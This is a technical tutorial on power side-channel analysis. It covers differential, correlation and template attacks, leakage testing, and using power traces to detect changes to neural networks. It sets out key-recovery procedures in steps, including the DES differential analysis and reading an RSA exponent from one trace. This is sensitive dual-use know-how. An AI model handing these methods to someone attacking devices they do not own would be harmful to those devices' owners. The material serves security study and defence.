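# Power side-channel leakage as a signal of data and control flow during neural network inference

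## Power traces and neural network inference: the basics

A power side channel leaks information about a computation through the electricity a chip draws. This happens because transistors draw current when they change state, and both the program and its data determine which transistors change. A power trace is a recording of that current, or of the voltage drop it causes, sampled over time. Researchers began publishing on power traces in the late 1990s, when they found that they could use them to extract secret keys from smart cards. By 2018, some had applied the same methods to neural networks. The computation of interest there is inference, which means running a trained network on a new input, such as an image or a second of speech.

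The power drawn during inference can reveal confidential details of a model. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) used side-channel measurements to recover the layers and weights of networks running on small chips. Power draw can also reveal that someone has altered the model, and *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) used it for this purpose.

### Why switching draws current

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) logic, which builds each gate from transistors working in opposition. In an inverter, the simplest gate, one transistor connects the output to the supply and another connects it to ground. While the output is steady, one of the two is off, so almost no current flows through them. When the output goes from 0 to 1, charge flows from the supply onto the output wire and the inputs of the gates it drives, which together act as a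 small capacitor. When the output returns to 0, that charge drains to ground. Current also flows straight from supply to ground for a brief moment in mid-switch, when both transistors conduct (Messerges, Dabbish and Sloan, 1999, *Investigations of Power Analysis Attacks on Smartcards*).

The usual formula for this dynamic power, as Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give it, is

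P = α × C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance that the gates must charge, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The activity factor α is the share of that capacitance that is charged and discharged in an average clock cycle. Power depends on the square of the voltage because charging the capacitance takes a charge of C × V, which the supply delivers at voltage V.

An imaginary small chip has 1 nanofarad of capacitance, a 3-volt supply, a 10 MHz clock and an activity factor of 0.10. It draws 0.10 × 10⁻⁹ × 9 × 10⁷ watts, or 9 milliwatts, which at 3 volts is a current of 3 milliamperes. If the next stretch of the program raises the activity factor to 0.11, the current rises to 3.3 milliamperes, even though the hardware hasn't changed. *SPARC* (2026), a study of leakage in processor designs, attributes the leakage to the activity factor because it depends on the data that the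 circuit handles.

The formula gives an average. For a single clock cycle, *Intelligent Circuit Design and Implementation with Machine Learning* (2022) adds up the power consumed at every capacitance that toggles. A sufficiently fine trace therefore roughly records how much capacitance toggled in each cycle.

Chips also draw static power, from current that leaks through transistors even when nothing switches. Engineers call this "leakage current", but in side-channel research "leakage" means the part of a trace that depends on the computation. *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018) treats static power as mostly constant and attributes the variation in a trace to switching. Sanjaya and colleagues caution that static power has grown as transistors have shrunk and now rivals dynamic power in many devices. A steady current raises the whole trace without changing its shape, so a larger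 static share does not in itself hide the signal.

### From the gates to the recording

All the gates on a chip draw current through a shared power distribution network, the metal wiring that carries the supply voltage across the chip. Paul and Zuzak explain that this network cannot hold the voltage perfectly steady when demand fluctuates, so switching anywhere causes small, brief voltage drops. A single measuring point can therefore pick up this activity without a probe on each gate, but it records the sum of everything on the chip, including any active timer or radio.

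The wiring also reshapes the signal. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, measured a neural network accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can configure after manufacture. They modelled the wiring as a resistor-capacitor filter. Current rises sharply in each clock cycle, then tails off into the next. They fitted a capacitor's charge and discharge curve to each cycle in turn, assigned the tail to the cycle that produced it, and subtracted it from the cycles that followed.

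To record the current, an experimenter places a small resistor, called a shunt, in series with the chip's supply or ground line. An oscilloscope can measure only voltage (Gierlichs, 2013), so the experimenter uses Ohm's law to calculate the current from the voltage across the shunt. With a 10-ohm shunt, the imaginary chip's currents of 3 and 3.3 milliamperes produce 30 and 33 millivolts, and the signal is the 3-millivolt difference. Published set-ups use similar resistors. Messerges and colleagues used 16 ohms for smart cards. Paul and Zuzak used 10 ohms, as did Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) in *Leaky Nets*. Wei and colleagues had only a few millivolts across their resistor, about the size of the noise, so they needed an amplifier. The amplifier passed only the changing part of the signal, and they had to restore the constant part by calculation.

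A digitiser then turns the voltage into numbers at a fixed sampling rate. *Power Analysis Part I* (Mooney, 2025), a lecture drawn from Mangard and colleagues' textbook on smart cards, describes a microcontroller with an 11 MHz clock, sampled every 4 nanoseconds, which is 250 million samples a second or about 23 per clock cycle. Paul and Zuzak took 96 million samples a second at 10-bit resolution, which distinguishes 1,024 voltage levels.

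Bandwidth is the range of frequencies that the probe, amplifier and digitiser let through. If it is too narrow, neighbouring cycles blur together. If it exceeds half the sampling rate, frequencies above that limit appear in the recording as lower frequencies. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, recommend limiting bandwidth to remove unwanted high-frequency artefacts, and Wei and colleagues filtered out everything above 60 MHz.

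To compare traces, the same sample number must correspond to the same moment in the program in every trace. A trigger removes most of the misalignment. The chip raises the voltage on one of its pins when the part of the program being measured begins, and the oscilloscope starts recording. Paul and Zuzak had their chip send such signals before and after each layer of the network, which may not be possible on a chip running somebody else's code. Software can correct the remaining misalignment. Kocher and colleagues slide each trace along a reference trace and keep the shift that minimizes the squared differences.

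### Signal, noise and averaging

Mooney writes each point of a trace as the sum of a constant, a part that depends on the operation, a part that depends on the data, and electrical noise. Paul and Zuzak group the operation and data parts as the "systematic" variation. This variation is the leakage, which an analyst wants to isolate from the constant and the noise.

Mooney's textbook example shows how large these parts can be. When the microcontroller loaded the same byte 10,000 times, the voltage at one fixed moment had a standard deviation of 1.63 millivolts. This variation is noise, because neither the operation nor the data changed. The experimenters then loaded all 256 possible byte values, 200 times each. The average voltage for each value ranged from 111.9 to 159.6 millivolts, and the averages fell into nine groups according to how many of the byte's eight bits were 1.

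The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. For the whole byte, the group averages have a variance of about 61 square millivolts and the noise has a variance of about 2.7, a ratio of roughly 23. If an analyst wants only one of the eight bits from the same recordings, the switching of the other seven counts as noise. The noise variance then rises to 57, the signal variance falls to about 7, and the ratio drops to around one-eighth.

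If one trace is too noisy, an experimenter can repeat the computation and average the traces. If the noise is independent across n traces and has variance σ² in each, the summed noise has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. Averaging therefore reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √n and leaves the part of the signal that repeats in every trace unchanged.

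Messerges and colleagues measured noise of 7.5 millivolts on a smart card, whereas one extra changing bit on the data bus moved the signal by only about 6.5 millivolts, so a reading from a single trace would often be wrong. Averaging reduces noise by the square root of the number of traces. They averaged 500 traces, which by this formula lowers the noise to about a third of a millivolt, and the nine signal levels separated cleanly. Paul and Zuzak averaged 150 traces of one network layer, which reduces noise by a factor of about 12.

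Averaging reduces noise in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so halving the noise takes four times as many runs. It only reduces noise that varies randomly from run to run. If the chip has warmed up since the reference recording, every new trace shifts in the same direction, and averaging more runs won't remove the shift. Misaligned traces are worse, because averaging them blurs the signal itself.

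### Data flow and control flow

Data flow means the values that pass through memory, buses, registers and arithmetic units. Control flow means the sequence of instructions that the processor executes, including which branches it takes and how many times it goes round each loop. A five-line program shows the difference:

```
s = b
for i = 0 to 3:
    s = s + w[i] * x[i]
if s < 0: s = 0
return s
```

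Let b be 1, the four values of w be 2, −1, 3 and 0, and those of x be 1, 2, 1 and 4. The program returns 4. If the third w is 5 instead of 3, the program returns 6. The processor executes the same instructions in the same order but on different numbers, so the data flow changes and the control flow does not. If the third w is −3, the sum is −2. The condition in the fourth line now holds, so the processor carries out an assignment that it skipped before, and the control flow changes as well.

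Gierlichs's rule of thumb is that the timing of a power trace shows the program's control flow and the amplitude shows the data. Kocher and colleagues give an example of each. They recorded a device twice as it ran an authentication command from the GSM mobile phone standard, with the same key but different starting data. The traces matched until a conditional branch, which took 20 clock cycles in one run and 41 in the other. Shifting one trace by 21 cycles realigned them. In another pair of traces, a routine that rearranges its input took the same time on two different messages, but the amplitudes clearly differed.

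The rule has exceptions. Different instructions also draw different amounts of power, so an observer can recognise them from amplitude. On some processors, multiplication takes longer for some operands than for others, so data alone can alter the timing.

### Inference on a microcontroller

The five-line program is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the products to a starting value b, called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The function in the fourth line is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and biases are set during training, and inference reads them without changing them.

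A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A microcontroller computes the layers in order, using the outputs of each as inputs to the next. Within a layer, the program runs nested loops. The outer loop steps through the outputs, and the inner loop steps through the weights that feed each output. Each inner step is one multiply-accumulate, in which the program fetches a weight and an input, multiplies them, and adds the product to a running sum. A fully connected layer with 64 inputs and 10 outputs takes 640 such steps. In a convolutional layer, common in image recognition, additional loops slide a small grid of weights across the image and repeat the calculation at each position. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per category, and the program picks the category with the largest number.

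Engineers usually store the weights for such chips as 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127, with a scale factor that relates them to the real numbers they represent. This takes a quarter of the memory of 32-bit floating-point weights. The program adds up the products of weights and inputs in a wider register, typically 32 bits, and scales the total back to 8 bits before the next layer. Other formats exist, and Maji and colleagues studied floating-point, fixed-point and binary networks.

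Microcontrollers suit power analysis because a simple core executes roughly one instruction at a time. Maji and colleagues could see separate power peaks for the multiplication, the addition and the ReLU on an 8-bit ATmega328P, the chip in the Arduino Uno hobby board. They kept all peripherals inactive during the run, which they considered realistic for a device that collects its data before computing.

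On a parallel chip, many multiply-accumulates switch in the same clock cycle, and the trace holds only their sum. If 1,000 similar units work at once on unrelated data, each contributes about a thousandth of the variation. This is the one-bit-in-eight problem on a larger scale, and it is part of why a data-centre GPU is much harder to read than a microcontroller. Repeating the same input helps, because the other units then repeat their activity and stop adding variation between runs. Parallel hardware can also partly compensate by running faster. The FPGA that Kocher and colleagues attacked leaked less information per encryption than their smart card, but it performed so many more encryptions per second that they recovered its key sooner, in 125 seconds from start to finish.

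## How data values show in power consumption

A power trace varies with the data because different values flip different numbers of bits. Smart card researchers used this to build leakage models, formulas that predict power from the values a program handles. An attacker could guess part of a secret key, predict the resulting power, and compare the prediction with a recorded trace. Two other methods, templates and the t-test, compare traces with one another and need no leakage model.

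### Hamming weight and Hamming distance

The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1 bits in it. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of positions where their bits differ. The exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕) of two values has a 1 at each of these positions, so the Hamming distance is the number of 1s in the result. In an example from Sanjaya and colleagues, 10110010 has a Hamming weight of 4, and its Hamming distance from 11011001 is 5.

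In CMOS logic a bit costs energy when it flips, so the usual model is

P = a × HD + b + noise

P is the power at one moment in the trace, and HD is the number of bits that flip at that moment. Each flipped bit adds an amount a, and b is the power the chip draws regardless of the data. Brier, Clavier and Olivier based an attack on this model in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (2004), though the model's assumptions had appeared in papers since 2000. They wrote HD as H(D ⊕ R), where H counts the 1s, D is the new value, and R, the reference state, is the value D replaces.

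R depends on the hardware. When a processor overwrites a register, a small store for one value, R is the register's old contents, and an analyst must know both values to predict the power. A bus, the set of wires between processor and memory, may carry addresses, instruction codes and data in turn, so R is whatever crossed it last. Some chips precharge the bus, resetting its wires before each transfer. If they reset the wires to 0, each 1 in the new value requires one flip, so the Hamming distance equals the Hamming weight and the new value alone predicts the power. If they reset the wires to 1, the number of flips equals the number of 0s, and power falls as the Hamming weight rises. The microcontroller in Mooney's lecture fits the Hamming-weight model, and each extra 1 in the byte moves the average voltage by roughly 6 millivolts.

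Brier and colleagues tested the Hamming distance model on an 8-bit chip that was known to leak. Their program loaded a byte, XORed it with a constant and stored the result. They ran it for all 256 values of the byte and calculated the Hamming distance between the byte and different reference states R. The power consumption followed this distance closely at two moments. At one, R was the byte's address, which had crossed the bus just before the byte. At the other, R was the code of the XOR instruction, which crossed just after. They report similar behaviour on a wide variety of chips, including 16-bit and 32-bit ones.

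The choice of power model also matters for a neural network. If the third weight in the five-line neuron program changes from 3 to 5, its binary form changes from 00000011 to 00000101. Both values have a Hamming weight of 2, so the Hamming weight model predicts the same power for fetching either one over a precharged bus. The Hamming distance model predicts a difference when the program updates the running sum. The sum is 1 before the program reaches this weight and becomes 4 with the old weight or 6 with the new one. Overwriting 001 with 100 flips two bits, while overwriting it with 110 flips three.

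Both models are approximations that treat every wire as equal and assume that a rise from 0 to 1 uses as much power as a fall from 1 to 0. Sanjaya and colleagues describe two refinements. The switching-distance model assigns 1 to a rise and 1 − d to a fall, where d is the relative difference in power between them. The stochastic model gives each bit its own coefficient, which the analyst fits by least squares to recordings with known data.

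### Differential power analysis

*Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) showed how to find a key from many traces when the signal in each is smaller than the noise. Its main example was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key. DES works in 16 rounds, and each round uses eight lookup tables called S-boxes. An S-box takes six bits of data XORed with six bits of key and returns four bits. To predict one of those four bits, an attacker needs to guess only six key bits, which have 64 possible values.

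The attacker records the power during many encryptions under the same key, notes the encrypted output of each, and proceeds as follows:

1. Guess the six key bits that enter one S-box in the last round.
2. Work backwards from each encrypted output, using the guess, to predict one bit that the chip handled at the start of that round.
3. Sort the traces into two groups, according to whether the predicted bit is 0 or 1.
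4. Average each group at every point in time and subtract one average from the other.
5. Look for a peak in the difference, then repeat with the other 63 guesses.

If the guess is right, every trace goes into the correct group. The two averages then differ only when the chip handles that bit, so plotting their difference gives a flat line with a few spikes. If the guess is wrong, the prediction matches the real bit only about half the time. Both groups then contain the same mixture of 0s and 1s, and the difference between their averages shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of traces.

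Each DES S-box has four output bits, so an attacker who tests a key guess against one bit can check it against the other three. Testing 64 guesses for each of the eight S-boxes, 512 in all, recovers 48 of the 56 key bits. The attacker can then find the last eight bits by trying at most 256 combinations.

On Mooney's microcontroller, a single bit of the byte changed the average voltage by about 5.3 millivolts, while the noise had a standard deviation of about 7.5. The method can detect a signal smaller than the noise in a single trace because averaging many traces reduces the noise. If m traces are split evenly into two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 2 × 7.5/√m millivolts, which is 1.5 for 100 traces and just under 0.5 for 1,000. With 1,000 traces, the 5.3-millivolt peak is about 11 standard deviations above zero.

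With 1,000 traces from a smart card, Kocher and colleagues could clearly see the spikes for the right guess above a modest amount of noise. With 10,000, they measured a single bit's effect at about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the standard deviation at that point. They also used the method on unfamiliar programs to test hypotheses about what a device was computing.

Some errors persist even with more traces. Brier and colleagues describe "ghost peaks", which appear for wrong key guesses and can exceed the peak for the correct key. One cause is that two keys can predict nearly the same bits. For the leftmost output bit of the fifth DES S-box, they give two keys whose predictions agree on 56 of the 64 possible inputs. If one is the correct key, the other should produce a peak about three-quarters as high.

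Another cause is that programmers often save memory by packing the outputs of two S-boxes into one byte of the stored table, which ties the neighbouring bits to the bit the attacker is predicting. On one unprotected 8-bit chip, the peak for the right key was positive for one of the four output bits and negative for the other three. Brier and colleagues reproduced these results in a simulation based on the Hamming distance and found that using far more than 200 traces did not change the ranking of the guesses.

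### Correlation power analysis

Correlation power analysis predicts the flips in a whole word instead of one bit. For each guess, the analyst calculates the Hamming distance that every trace should show, then measures how closely these predictions follow the recorded power. The measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here hᵢ is the prediction for trace i, pᵢ is the power recorded at one moment in that trace, and h̄ and p̄ are their averages. The coefficient is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. The analyst does not need to know a or b, because the formula removes the scale and the offset.

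Suppose an imaginary chip XORs a known 4-bit input with a secret 4-bit key and puts the result on a bus that it precharges to 0. The voltage is 20 millivolts plus 5 for each 1 in the result, with up to 1 millivolt of noise either way. The secret key is 1010. Five runs produce the following readings, shown beside the Hamming weights that three guesses predict:

| Input | Reading (mV) | Guess 1010 | Guess 1011 | Guess 0110 |
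|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1011 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0011 | 31 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0100 | 34 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0101 | 40 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Correlation | | 0.99 | 0.76 | −0.46 |

For the right guess, the predictions average 2 and the readings average 30. The predictions differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the readings differ from theirs by −9, −6, 1, 4 and 10. The products of the paired differences add up to 48. The squared differences add up to 10 for the predictions and 234 for the readings, so r = 48/√(10 × 234), or about 0.99.

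The guess 1011 has one wrong bit but still has a correlation of 0.76. Brier and colleagues show that, over random inputs, k wrong bits in an m-bit word multiply the correct guess's correlation by (m − 2k)/m. One wrong bit in four should therefore halve the correlation, and two should reduce it to zero. The guess 0110 has two wrong bits but a correlation of −0.46, because five traces are too few to bring the correlations reliably close to their expected values.

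When the analyst doesn't know the reference state R, XOR alone leaves the key ambiguous, because a different key combined with a different R can predict the same bit flips. The S-boxes resolve this ambiguity because they are nonlinear. After the value has passed through an S-box, the analyst can test the key and R together and keep the pair that best fits the measured power.

On an unprotected 8-bit DES implementation, Brier and colleagues needed only 40 traces to rank the correct key guess first for all eight S-boxes. The correct guesses had correlations of 0.87 to 0.92, and the best wrong guesses had 0.67 to 0.77. On a 32-bit implementation, they used 100 traces, and the correlations were 0.47 to 0.82 for the correct guesses and 0.29 to 0.43 for the best wrong ones. They knew that implementation's tables and reference state in advance, so the second result is weak evidence of what an outsider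 could do.

This dependence on the model is the method's main drawback. DPA can still work on a hard-wired encryption circuit whose internal transitions the analyst cannot predict. Researchers later applied the correlation method to neural networks, guessing a weight instead of a key.

### How many traces a weak correlation needs

The true correlation, written ρ, depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR:

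ρ = √(SNR / (1 + SNR))

Mooney's microcontroller had a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 23 for the whole byte, so a perfect prediction of the Hamming weight would correlate with the voltage at about 0.98. According to Brier and colleagues, predicting only l of the m bits in a word multiplies the correlation by √(l/m), so predicting one bit in eight would lower it from 0.98 to about 0.35. They tested the rule on a 32-bit chip by predicting only four bits, and measured a correlation of 0.20, compared with the expected value of about 0.26.

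A correlation calculated from n traces scatters around the true value. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that makes the scatter easy to handle:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If the data are roughly normal, z is also roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). It centres on z(ρ), the value that the formula gives for ρ. For a wrong guess with no true correlation, it centres on zero.

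The analyst wants the right guess to beat a wrong one. If the two estimates are independent, their variances add, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2/(n − 3)). For the right guess to win 99.99% of the time, its average lead z(ρ) must be 3.72 of these standard deviations. Solving for n gives

n = 3 + 2 × (3.72 / z(ρ))²

For a correlation of 0.1, z(ρ) is 0.1003 and the analyst needs about 2,750 traces. For small correlations, z(ρ) almost equals ρ, so the number of traces needed is about 28/ρ². A correlation of 0.01 therefore requires about 277,000 traces, roughly a hundred times as many.

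The 99.99% figure applies to a comparison with one wrong guess. A key byte has 256 candidates, so there are 255 wrong guesses, and the probability that at least one beats the correct guess is no more than about 2.5%. Ghost peaks make this error more likely, because some wrong guesses have a true correlation well above zero and the correct guess leads them by less.

If an analyst can predict the activity of only one of 1,000 similar units on a parallel chip, the correlation falls by a factor of about 32 and the analyst needs about 1,000 times as many traces.

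### Template attacks

An analyst cannot average over thousands of traces if a device uses the secret only once. *Template Attacks* (Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, 2002) showed how to work from a single trace. The method requires a second, identical device that the analyst can program freely.

"Template Attacks" demonstrates its method on RC4, a cipher that uses its key to shuffle a 256-byte table at the start and then keeps changing the table without further input. A well-designed system rarely lets an attacker record the same shuffle twice. Subtracting one trace from another did not help, and in one comparison, two traces made with the same key differed more than two made with different keys. Consistent differences between keys appeared only after averaging several dozen traces.

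The analyst therefore studies the noise in advance. On the practice device, the analyst runs the operation about 1,000 times for each candidate value and averages the traces to get the expected signal for that candidate. The analyst then selects the points in time where the averages differ most. Subtracting a candidate's average from each of its traces leaves the noise at those points. The analyst calculates how the noise varies at each point and how it varies jointly at every pair of points, and stores the results in a table called the covariance matrix. The average and the matrix form the template for that candidate.

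To classify an unknown trace, the analyst subtracts each template's average in turn. Whatever is left would have to be noise if that candidate were the right one, and the template gives the probability of noise like it. The analyst chooses the candidate with the highest probability. If the noise is normal, this probability depends mainly on

d² = nᵀ Σ⁻¹ n

where n is the list of leftover values and Σ is the covariance matrix. This is a squared distance in units of noise. A 2-millivolt discrepancy adds a lot at a quiet point and little at a noisy one, and the matrix prevents the analyst from counting the same disturbance twice when it affects several neighbouring points.

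When two candidates are equally likely and have the same noise, the error rate is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than Δ/2 standard deviations above its mean. Here Δ is the difference between the candidates' averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the averages differ by half a standard deviation at one point, the analyst picks the wrong candidate 40% of the time. With 42 such points and independent noise, Δ grows to 0.5 × √42, or about 3.2, and the error rate falls to about 5%.

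Chari and colleagues used 42 points for each byte of the RC4 key. When they treated the points as independent, they misclassified up to 35% of the traces for some similar keys. When they used the full covariance matrix on ten key bytes chosen for their similarity, they correctly identified 99.3% of traces on average and 98.1% in the worst case. They did not test all 256 possible bytes, but extrapolated a success rate of about 95% for the full set.

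Small errors add up over a long key, so they also tried keeping every candidate whose probability was within a factor of about 400 of the best. This retained the right byte 99.8% of the time and left an average of 1.04 candidates. They then matched the first two bytes together, using 84 points, which eliminated nearly all the remaining mistakes in the first byte.

### Test vector leakage assessment

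A laboratory that certifies chips cannot try every known attack, and an attack may fail only because the tester lacked skill. In *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015) describe a test that does not require an attack. They first presented it at a workshop in 2011, and it became known as test vector leakage assessment (TVLA).

The laboratory records two sets of traces, A and B, in which the chip handles different data. At every point in time it calculates Welch's t:

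t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

For each set, x̄ is the average, s² is the variance and n is the number of traces. The numerator is the same difference of averages that DPA uses. The denominator estimates how much that difference would vary from noise alone.

Goodwill and colleagues use AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, as their example cipher. In the fixed-versus-random test, the chip encrypts one fixed input repeatedly for set A and a series of effectively random inputs for set B, with the same key throughout. The laboratory considers only the middle third of the encryption, because near the beginning and end the chip handles the input and output, which differ between the sets anyway. Up to 896 further tests sort the random-input traces by the value of a bit or byte inside the cipher, which the laboratory can calculate because it knows the key.

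The threshold for t is 4.5 in either direction. If the two sets had the same true average, t would cross it at any one point with a probability of about 6.8 in a million (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026, *Beyond TVLA*). But in a trace with 100,000 independent points, t would have about an even chance of crossing the threshold somewhere even if the chip leaked nothing. Goodwill and colleagues therefore require two separate experiments, and a chip fails only if t crosses the threshold at the same point and in the same direction in both.

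The testers tried the procedure on three devices. An unprotected smart card failed after four minutes of recording, with a largest t of 74.9 in the fixed-versus-random test. An unprotected FPGA failed after 50 minutes, with a largest t of 190. An FPGA protected by masking, which mixes random numbers into the computation, passed after three hours and 216,000 traces. Its largest t was 3.94, but that excludes the fixed-versus-random test, which the testers could not run because the device's operating mode did not let them repeat an encryption with the same key and data.

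Failing the test means that the data affect the average power at some point in the trace, not that anyone can extract the key. The denominator shrinks as the laboratory records more traces, so t grows with √n for any real difference, however small. With noise of 7.5 millivolts, a difference of 1 millivolt reaches 4.5 at about 2,280 traces per set, and a difference of 0.1 millivolts takes 100 times as many. The values of 74.9 and 190 therefore don't show which of the two unprotected devices leaks more, since the FPGA ran for much longer.

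A pass is harder to interpret because, as Mikulec and colleagues point out, failing to reject a hypothesis does not make it true. The laboratory may have recorded too few traces, or the fixed input may happen to draw about the same power as the average random one. The t-test also compares only averages, one point at a time. If the power reading in set A is always 30 millivolts and in set B is 20 or 40 with equal probability, the averages match and t stays near zero, even though the difference would be obvious on a graph.

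Other tests can detect such differences. For a neural network, Mikulec and colleagues use one that compares whole distributions. Pearson's χ² test can also detect them, but the analyst must first sort the readings into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. A classifier trained to distinguish the two sets can combine evidence from many points and cope with misaligned traces, but it needs extra recordings for training and validation.

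The t-test requires few resources and is easy to standardise, which helps to explain its wide use. Saarinen, of the security company PQShield, describes the test as the basis of ISO 17825. He expects that standard to supply the side-channel tests for the higher security levels of FIPS 140-3, the main US and Canadian standard for cryptographic hardware.

### From finding secrets to detecting changes

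Checking whether a neural network has changed means testing whether new traces from a device in use differ from reference traces of the intended model by more than noise. This doesn't require recovering the weights. Template matching and the t-test suit this task because they work directly from the traces, while DPA and CPA are awkward for it because they start from a guess about a particular value.

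An attacker with templates compares many candidates, but a checker can build a single template, for the intended model, and set a limit on a trace's distance d² from it. If the noise is normally distributed and the template is accurate, d² averages 42 for a template with 42 points and exceeds 76 in only about 1 in 1,000 traces. A trace beyond the limit is suspicious even if the checker doesn't know what else the device might be running.

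Chari and colleagues could choose points where they knew their candidates differed. A checker doesn't know where a change will show, so the template has to cover much more of the trace, and every added point adds noise. The standard deviation of d² is √(2N) for N points, which is about 9 for 42 points and about 141 for 10,000. A change that adds 50 to d² would stand out with 42 points but be lost in the noise with 10,000.

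For the t-test, the reference traces become set A and the new traces set B. The checker must feed the device the same input for both sets, because a different input would change t as readily as a different model would. Repeating the input also keeps noise low, at 1.63 millivolts on Mooney's microcontroller. One extra flipped bit, which shifts the voltage there by about 6 millivolts, would give an average t of about 26 with 100 traces in each set.

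The test is also sensitive to temperature changes in the chip or the measuring equipment, which can produce false positives. Goodwill and colleagues therefore recommend interleaving the recordings of the two sets. A checker cannot do this, because the reference set was recorded before the suspected change. On the same microcontroller, a drift of 1 millivolt between the two recording sessions would push t past 4.5 with 108 traces per set, even if the model had not changed.

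## How the sequence of instructions shows in power consumption

Different instructions switch different parts of a processor, so an observer can often tell from a power trace which instructions the processor is executing. Attackers have used this to read secret keys, and researchers have used it to track a running program and check whether anyone has altered it.

### Why instructions draw different power

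A multiplication switches many more gates than a NOP, an instruction that does nothing except take up time. An instruction that reads memory drives the address and data buses, whose long wires have a large capacitance. A jump changes the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction.

The same instruction can consume different amounts of power each time it runs. *On Code Execution Tracking via Power Side-Channel* (Liu, Wei et al., 2016) lists four influences on an instruction's power consumption: its type, the values it handles, the instruction before it, and noise. The previous instruction matters because it leaves values on the buses and in the registers, and power consumption depends partly on how the next instruction changes them.

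Many processors also overlap their instructions in a pipeline. While the chip executes one instruction, it decodes the next and fetches the one after that, so the power in each clock cycle is the sum of all three activities. Three stages and 152 types of instruction give about 3.5 million combinations, too many to record a template for each. An analyst who knows how the pipeline works can model the overlap instead. *Exploring Cortex M Microarchitectural Side Channel Information Leakage* inferred the pipelines of two common ARM microcontroller cores, the Cortex-M4 and M7, from the timing of their instructions.

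### How an extra loop iteration shifts the trace

The five-line neuron program runs its loop four times. If someone changes the limit to add a fifth pass, and each pass takes 12 clock cycles, every instruction after the loop runs 12 cycles later. On a 10 MHz chip sampled 250 million times a second, that delay is 300 samples.

If changing one number in a program makes extra code run, the rest of the power trace shifts in time, and an analyst who compares the old and new traces sample by sample is then comparing different instructions. A t-test could cross its threshold at thousands of points because of that one change. The analyst can tell where the change took effect from the point where the traces first diverge, and how long the extra code ran from the shift that realigns them. A conditional branch also shifts the rest of the trace when its two paths take different amounts of time.

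### Reading an RSA key from one trace

In simple power analysis (SPA), an attacker reads operations directly from the shape of one or a few power traces. The standard example is RSA, a cipher that decrypts a message c by raising it to a secret power d and taking the remainder after division by a public number n. A common method, square-and-multiply, works through the binary digits of d from left to right. It starts with c for the first digit, which is always 1. For each later digit, it squares the result, then multiplies by c if the digit is 1. It takes the remainder after every operation.

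With n = 55, c = 8 and d = 27, which is 11011 in binary, the calculation runs as follows:

| Key bit | Operations | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with c | 8 |
| 1 | Square, multiply | 9, 17 |
| 0 | Square | 14 |
| 1 | Square, multiply | 31, 28 |
| 1 | Square, multiply | 14, 2 |

Suppose that squaring gives a reading of about 30 millivolts on an imaginary chip and multiplying gives about 34, with a short dip between operations. The trace then has seven plateaus, at 30, 34, 30, 30, 34, 30 and 34 millivolts. An attacker can read the key in four steps:

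1. Label each plateau S for square or M for multiply, which gives S M S S M S M.
2. Start a new group at every S, because each new key bit begins with a squaring. The groups are SM, S, SM and SM.
3. Write 1 for SM and 0 for S, which gives 1011.
4. Add the leading 1, which gives 11011, or 27.

The attacker needs neither c nor any of the intermediate results. Even if squarings and multiplications looked identical, the attacker could still learn something about the key by counting them. A 5-bit key always takes four squarings, so seven plateaus mean three multiplications and therefore four 1s in the key, which leaves only four possible keys.

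The programmer can hide the pattern by multiplying every time and discarding the result when the bit is 0. This works only if an observer cannot tell the dummy operations from the real ones. Sanjaya and colleagues describe an attack by Saito and colleagues on a related defence in open-source libraries such as GNU MP. These libraries process several key bits at a time and load dummy values along with the one they need. The attackers trained a neural network to distinguish the real loads from the dummies, and the network needed only one trace of the decryption.

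### From keys to whole programs

An attacker can read an RSA key by distinguishing just two long operations, but recovering a program requires distinguishing all the chip's instructions, each of which may last a single cycle. Analysts usually do this by building a template for each type of instruction from power recordings made with varying data.

In 2010, Eisenbarth, Paar and Weghenkel published an early complete method for identifying the instructions a small microcontroller runs from its power consumption. Liu and colleagues report that it identified the type of instruction correctly about 60% of the time at best. Msgna, Markantonakis and Mayes (2014), in *Precise Instruction-Level Side Channel Profiling of Embedded Processors*, also extracted instructions from a processor's leakage and compared several ways to improve recognition. These included principal component analysis (PCA), which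 condenses a long stretch of trace into a few numbers that retain most of its variation.

In *SCANDALee*, Strobel, Bache and colleagues (2015) measured a chip's electromagnetic field at several places on its surface, whereas a shunt resistor would give only a single total for the chip. They recognised more than 95% of instructions in test code and nearly 90% in real programs, compared with the 40% to 70% they reported for earlier work.

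Even 95% accuracy per instruction is low for recovering a program. If errors are independent, the chance of reading ten instructions in a row correctly is about 60%, and for 100 instructions about 0.6%. But a program allows only certain sequences of instructions, and an analyst who has the code can use those constraints to correct mistakes.

### Correcting errors with a hidden Markov model

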